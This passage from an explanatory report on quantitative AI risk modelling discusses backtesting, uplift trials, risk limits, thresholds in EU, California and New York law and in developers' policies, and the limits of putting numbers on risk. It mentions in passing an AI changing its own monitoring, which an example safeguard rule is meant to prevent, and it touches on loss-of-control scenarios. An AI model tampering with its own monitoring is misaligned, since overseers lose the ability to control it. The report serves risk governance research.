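Testing nine scenarios at once would be better. If 90% intervals for the year's losses are well calibrated, three or more of the nine true figures should fall outside them only about 5% of the time. If the intervals are too narrow and contain the true figure only 60% of the time, three or more will fall outside about 77% of the time. A single year of good records could therefore reveal serious overconfidence. Nobody can currently run this test on SaferAI's models, because their intervals describe the expected loss, not the loss in a particular year, and the usual databases do not sort losses into those nine scenarios. The calculation also assumes that the nine errors are independent,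 although all the models rely on the same two benchmarks.

Even a successful backtest on years before attackers used AI would not test a model's estimate of uplift. To do that, Jackson and colleagues suggest trials that test one part of a model. For example, Murray and colleagues' model gives attackers using the AI of October 2025 a 66% chance of Initial Access. Suppose testers make 100 attempts with that AI against suitable networks. If 45 succeed, the estimate is almost certainly wrong for those networks. If 62 succeed, the result is consistent with the estimate, but also with an estimate of 55% or 70%.

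Modellers should compare the trial's result with the model's estimate before they put the result into the model, because a result cannot be used to test an estimate that was based on it. A trial also doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the other steps. In the same model, the range for Execution is 20% to 90%, which alone can change the annual loss by a factor of 4.5.

### Keeping a record of assumptions

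A sound risk model may become outdated. Jackson and colleagues recommend a register that lists the assumption behind each number, the evidence for it and how confident the modellers are. Whoever maintains the model can then check the register against new incident reports, intelligence on attackers and logs of how people use AI systems.

Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally thought it should be revised in response to events, not only on a schedule. Suitable triggers include the release of a much more capable AI, a new kind of attack, an important test result or the failure of a central assumption. By these criteria, SaferAI's December 2025 estimates have been due for revision since at least April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview saturated Cybench. Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos Preview also undermined the assumption that attackers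 have full use of the best AI.

A register would have helped catch the clinic's mistake only if somebody had written down the assumption that the software and the backup fail independently. Assumptions about structure are the easiest to leave out because they do not appear as numbers.

### Good enough for a stated purpose

None of these checks can show that a model is accurate in general, so it is more useful to ask whether it is good enough for a particular decision. Jackson and colleagues argue that the same model may be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another. Suppose two teams estimate the yearly harm from criminals' use of an AI system, and how much of it each of three safeguards would prevent:

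| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without safeguards | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Prevented by blocking suspicious accounts | $60 million | $900 million |
| Prevented by monitoring conversations | $40 million | $500 million |
| Prevented by giving defenders early access | $20 million | $150 million |

The two teams' estimates of total risk differ by a factor of ten, but both teams rank the safeguards in the same order, with blocking accounts first. A developer with enough staff for only one safeguard can therefore start blocking accounts without finding out which estimate is right.

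If each safeguard costs $50 million a year, knowing their order is no longer enough to decide which to use. Only blocking suspicious accounts is worth its cost under Model A, but all three safeguards are worth it under Model B. If a regulator allows at most $1 billion of expected harm, the system passes under Model A with no safeguards, but fails under Model B even with suspicious accounts blocked.

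Murray and colleagues advise against relying on their exact figures but still consider their results useful for setting priorities. That is reasonable for comparing safeguards within a scenario. Comparing scenarios is riskier, because quirks in the language model's ranges made the risk from espionage appear to fall, and an error of that kind can change the ranking of scenarios as well as the totals.

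Clearing a system for release requires an upper bound, a figure that the true risk is very unlikely to exceed. An analyst cannot get one just by taking a high percentile from a simulation, because the simulation leaves out unlisted scenarios and often the tail. A better method is to replace doubtful estimates with the worst values they could have. In the baseline ransomware model, the groups make 2,000 attempts a year and each success costs $815,000. If every attempt succeeded, the loss would be $1.63 billion a year. If that loss is acceptable, the analyst doesn't need to settle the estimates for the nine steps. The bound still depends on the number of attempts and the harm per success, which have no natural maximum.

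Touzet and colleagues describe a scale by the risk analyst Paté-Cornell for matching the analysis to the decision. At level 0 the analyst only names the hazard. The later levels add a worst case (1), a plausible upper bound (2), a best estimate (3), a curve showing the chance of each size of loss (4) and a set of curves showing how far the sources disagree (5). Touzet and colleagues recommend the higher levels for important decisions about AI. But a higher level is not always more useful, since a convincing upper bound at level 2 would do more to justify a release than a best estimate at level 3.

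### Limits stated as risk

The US aviation standard mentioned at the start limits the most serious failures to one per billion flight-hours. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, that is one failure in about 330 years.

Nobody can confirm such a rate by flying, because the rule of 3 / n would require three billion hours without a failure, which would take this fleet 1,000 years. Engineers have to calculate the rate from the parts instead. If an aircraft has three independent controls and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any hour, all three fail together once in a billion hours. This calculation is correct only if the controls do fail independently. A single fault that disables all three once in a million hours would make the failure rate 1,000 times the limit.

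This method is hard to apply to AI because, as Touzet and colleagues explain, an AI model does not consist of parts that engineers can assess separately. A developer could still apply it to the safeguards around the model, such as monitoring and human review, but would need to test whether those safeguards fail together.

A risk limit for AI would also need a unit. Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour, so the permitted number of accidents grows with the amount of flying. For AI, regulators might instead cap the yearly risk from each system. If 20 systems each have a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined yearly chance is about 1 in 500. Someone would have to decide whether that total is acceptable and how to divide it among systems as more are released.

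The choice of statistic also matters. Banks often use value at risk, the loss they expect not to exceed with a stated probability, such as 95%. In the earlier example, 10,000 firms share an accounting program and face a 1% chance each year of losing $10 billion between them. Their 95% value at risk is zero, because they lose nothing in 99 years out of 100. Their average loss in the worst 5% of years, which banks call conditional value at risk, is $2 billion. A regulator who capped only the 95% value at risk would put no limit on the size of such a loss, as long as its probability stayed below 5%.

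Touzet and colleagues found that none of the five industries they reviewed relies on probabilities alone. An airliner, for example, must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. Touzet and colleagues propose combining probabilities with fixed requirements for AI too, and argue that the probability of the most severe harms "must be zero". That goes further than the aviation rule, which guarantees only that the aircraft can survive one specified failure. They acknowledge that nobody can yet prove that an AI system's probability of causing such harms is zero, and call for research into systems whose safety people can verify. Until then, a developer could adopt rules closer to the aviation one, such as "no single failed safeguard may let the AI change its own monitoring".

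### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York regulate severe risks from advanced AI, but none sets a maximum probability for a stated harm.

In Europe, developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice or by other means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), their duties under the Act took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement was to begin a year later. Companies that sign the Code promise to adopt a framework for keeping systemic risks "acceptable". Jackson and colleagues report that Measure 3.3, which covers risk modelling, calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them.

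The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) recognises that signatories will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. A simple capability test might be enough for a weak model, but it is hard to see what could conclusively rule out an unprecedented event for a strong one. The developer of a strong model would therefore still need to match the state of the art, which is undefined. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless described the chapter in July 2025 as a minimum standard that might influence expectations worldwide.

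California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), lists four main duties for the developers covered: publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The assessments concern the developer's internal use of its models, and the law requires only a summary of them.

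The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to $1 billion of damage. People often leave out serious injuries when they describe this threshold. More importantly, the figures define how bad an event must be, and only the word "material" indicates how likely. A 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same disaster might both qualify, or only the first might. The law's stated purpose is transparency, and its findings, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), add that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

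New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. According to Jackson and colleagues, it requires large developers to adopt and disclose safety frameworks for severe harms, such as automated crime or help with biological weapons, and to report critical safety incidents.

A developer could meet duties of this kind with a qualitative assessment. The laws give developers a reason to build risk models and may give outsiders more to examine, but they do not yet require a numerical risk estimate that anyone could compare with a limit.

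### What developers publish

No leading developer appears to have published a full quantitative risk model like SaferAI's. In December 2025, Touzet and colleagues found that public estimates of AI risk mostly measured capability. Google DeepMind came closest with its study of attack costs, but it estimates how much attackers could save rather than how much their victims would lose. Companies may have unpublished models.

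Their published thresholds are mostly qualitative. *Toward Risk Thresholds*, in which Jackson and colleagues compared them as of January 2026, gives these examples for cyberattacks:

| Developer | When a model crosses a threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | It removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations |
| Amazon | It gives a moderately skilled person material help in finding and exploiting valuable new flaws |
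| Google | It helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta | It could bring about a stated outcome, such as automated attacks on well-defended networks |

At the time, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk but had not specified thresholds for it. Jackson and colleagues object that many existing thresholds are only weakly linked to evidence. They want quantitative thresholds, so that people can tell when a system is approaching one. If a threshold relies on a phrase such as "material help", a company may discover only after testing that it disagrees with its evaluators about what the phrase means.

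Google's wording is the most interesting of the four because it refers to expected harm, which is what a risk model estimates. Google would need at least a rough estimate of that harm to know whether a system had crossed the threshold. If Google published the estimate, others could check whether "severe scale" means $100 million or $10 billion.

### Who should build the models and who should check them

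Some participants in the Jackson and colleagues workshop thought that developers should produce at least the basic risk models for their own systems, and that outside evaluators should then challenge or extend them with independent information. Developers know the most about their own AI, but they also have a motive to produce a low estimate. Outside evaluators therefore need the power to change a model's structure as well as its numbers. In the clinic example, evaluators who could change only the numbers might check all five inputs and still miss the stolen password.

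The paper warns against an organisation selling services to a developer and later auditing that developer. It suggests assigning evaluators at random so that developers cannot choose lenient ones. Participants mentioned insurers and product-testing laboratories as possible models for the institutions needed.

Participants favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public would see the main findings and trusted technical bodies would see detailed scenarios and values. They also thought that a model's structure is often more useful to share than its numbers, which may be more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere. But withholding the numbers makes a model harder to check. Readers can spot the inconsistent units behind SaferAI's estimate of 350 attempts per ransomware group only because SaferAI published the numbers. If values stay secret, the trusted bodies need enough staff to check them themselves.

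A developer that reveals a danger before it has a remedy may also face lawsuits. Participants proposed legal protection for disclosures made in good faith. They pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began because airlines hesitated to share data directly with regulators. They wanted a similar independent body for AI, run by neither government nor industry.

Someone would then have to combine the results of competing models. The obvious precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which does this for climate models. But the workshop paper notes that the panel's need for consensus has exposed it to political pressure, and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. AI companies and governments would have similar reasons to prefer low figures. A small expert body could work faster than a large panel but might struggle to win trust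 or obtain information. The workshop did not choose between the two approaches.

Participants also disagreed about whether to use language models as estimators. The models' estimates might be inaccurate, and even good ones might not persuade policymakers. A developer would find it especially hard to persuade them if it used its own AI to show that the same AI was safe.

### When a number is worse than none

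All this effort assumes that rough numbers are better than none, which some safety engineers would dispute. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, does not accept probabilistic risk assessments as evidence for certification. Touzet and colleagues explain that the programme accepts only evidence that inspectors can verify by observation, measurement or test, and nobody can verify a probability of disaster that way. A submarine's builders have to show, for example, that the hull withstands the required pressure.

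The case against quantifying risk is even stronger for AI. People give too much weight to figures, especially precise ones, even when the evidence behind them is poor. A board that might wait if told "we do not understand how this system would behave" may instead compare the loss with the revenue if told "the estimated loss is $200 million". Caveats tend to disappear as a figure passes from a technical report to a summary and then to a headline. Because the inputs are so uncertain, someone who wants a particular answer can usually reach it with assumptions that each look reasonable.

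A wrong estimate can lead to a worse decision than no estimate, as the two models of criminal misuse show. Suppose Model B is right, but a cautious regulator has only Model A. Model A's estimate of $200 million is under the $1 billion limit, so the regulator clears the system, and the real harm is $2 billion a year. Without any estimate, the regulator would have insisted on safeguards.

Now suppose the developer would have released the system without safeguards anyway. Model A is still wrong by a factor of ten, but it estimates that blocking suspicious accounts would prevent $60 million of harm at a cost of $50 million. The developer blocks them and actually prevents $900 million of harm. The value of a bad estimate therefore depends on what people would have done without it. Estimates are most dangerous when people use them to justify relaxing a precaution, and they should have to pass a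 much stricter test for that use than for adding one.

Defenders of quantification reply that explicit numbers can be corrected. Murray and colleagues argue that specific figures, unlike qualitative assessments, let experts see exactly where they disagree. For example, nobody could have found the mistaken count of ransomware attempts if the report had said only that gangs attack "frequently". Touzet and colleagues add that analysts can improve numerical estimates over time by comparing them with trials and incident records. They also accept that numbers are not automatically more accurate than words.

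For cyber misuse, the reply is persuasive as long as somebody has the data and time to make the corrections. For loss of control, it is only partly true. Readers can correct errors in the reasoning, such as the faulty severity score in the bow-tie preprint, but they have no record they could use to check whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1% or 77%.

Correcting an estimate also requires figures for its parts, not just the total. When Carlsmith doubled the overall estimate in 2022 without giving new figures for the six premises, readers could not tell whether Carlsmith now expected powerful AI sooner, thought it harder to make safe, or was less confident that people would contain its failures.
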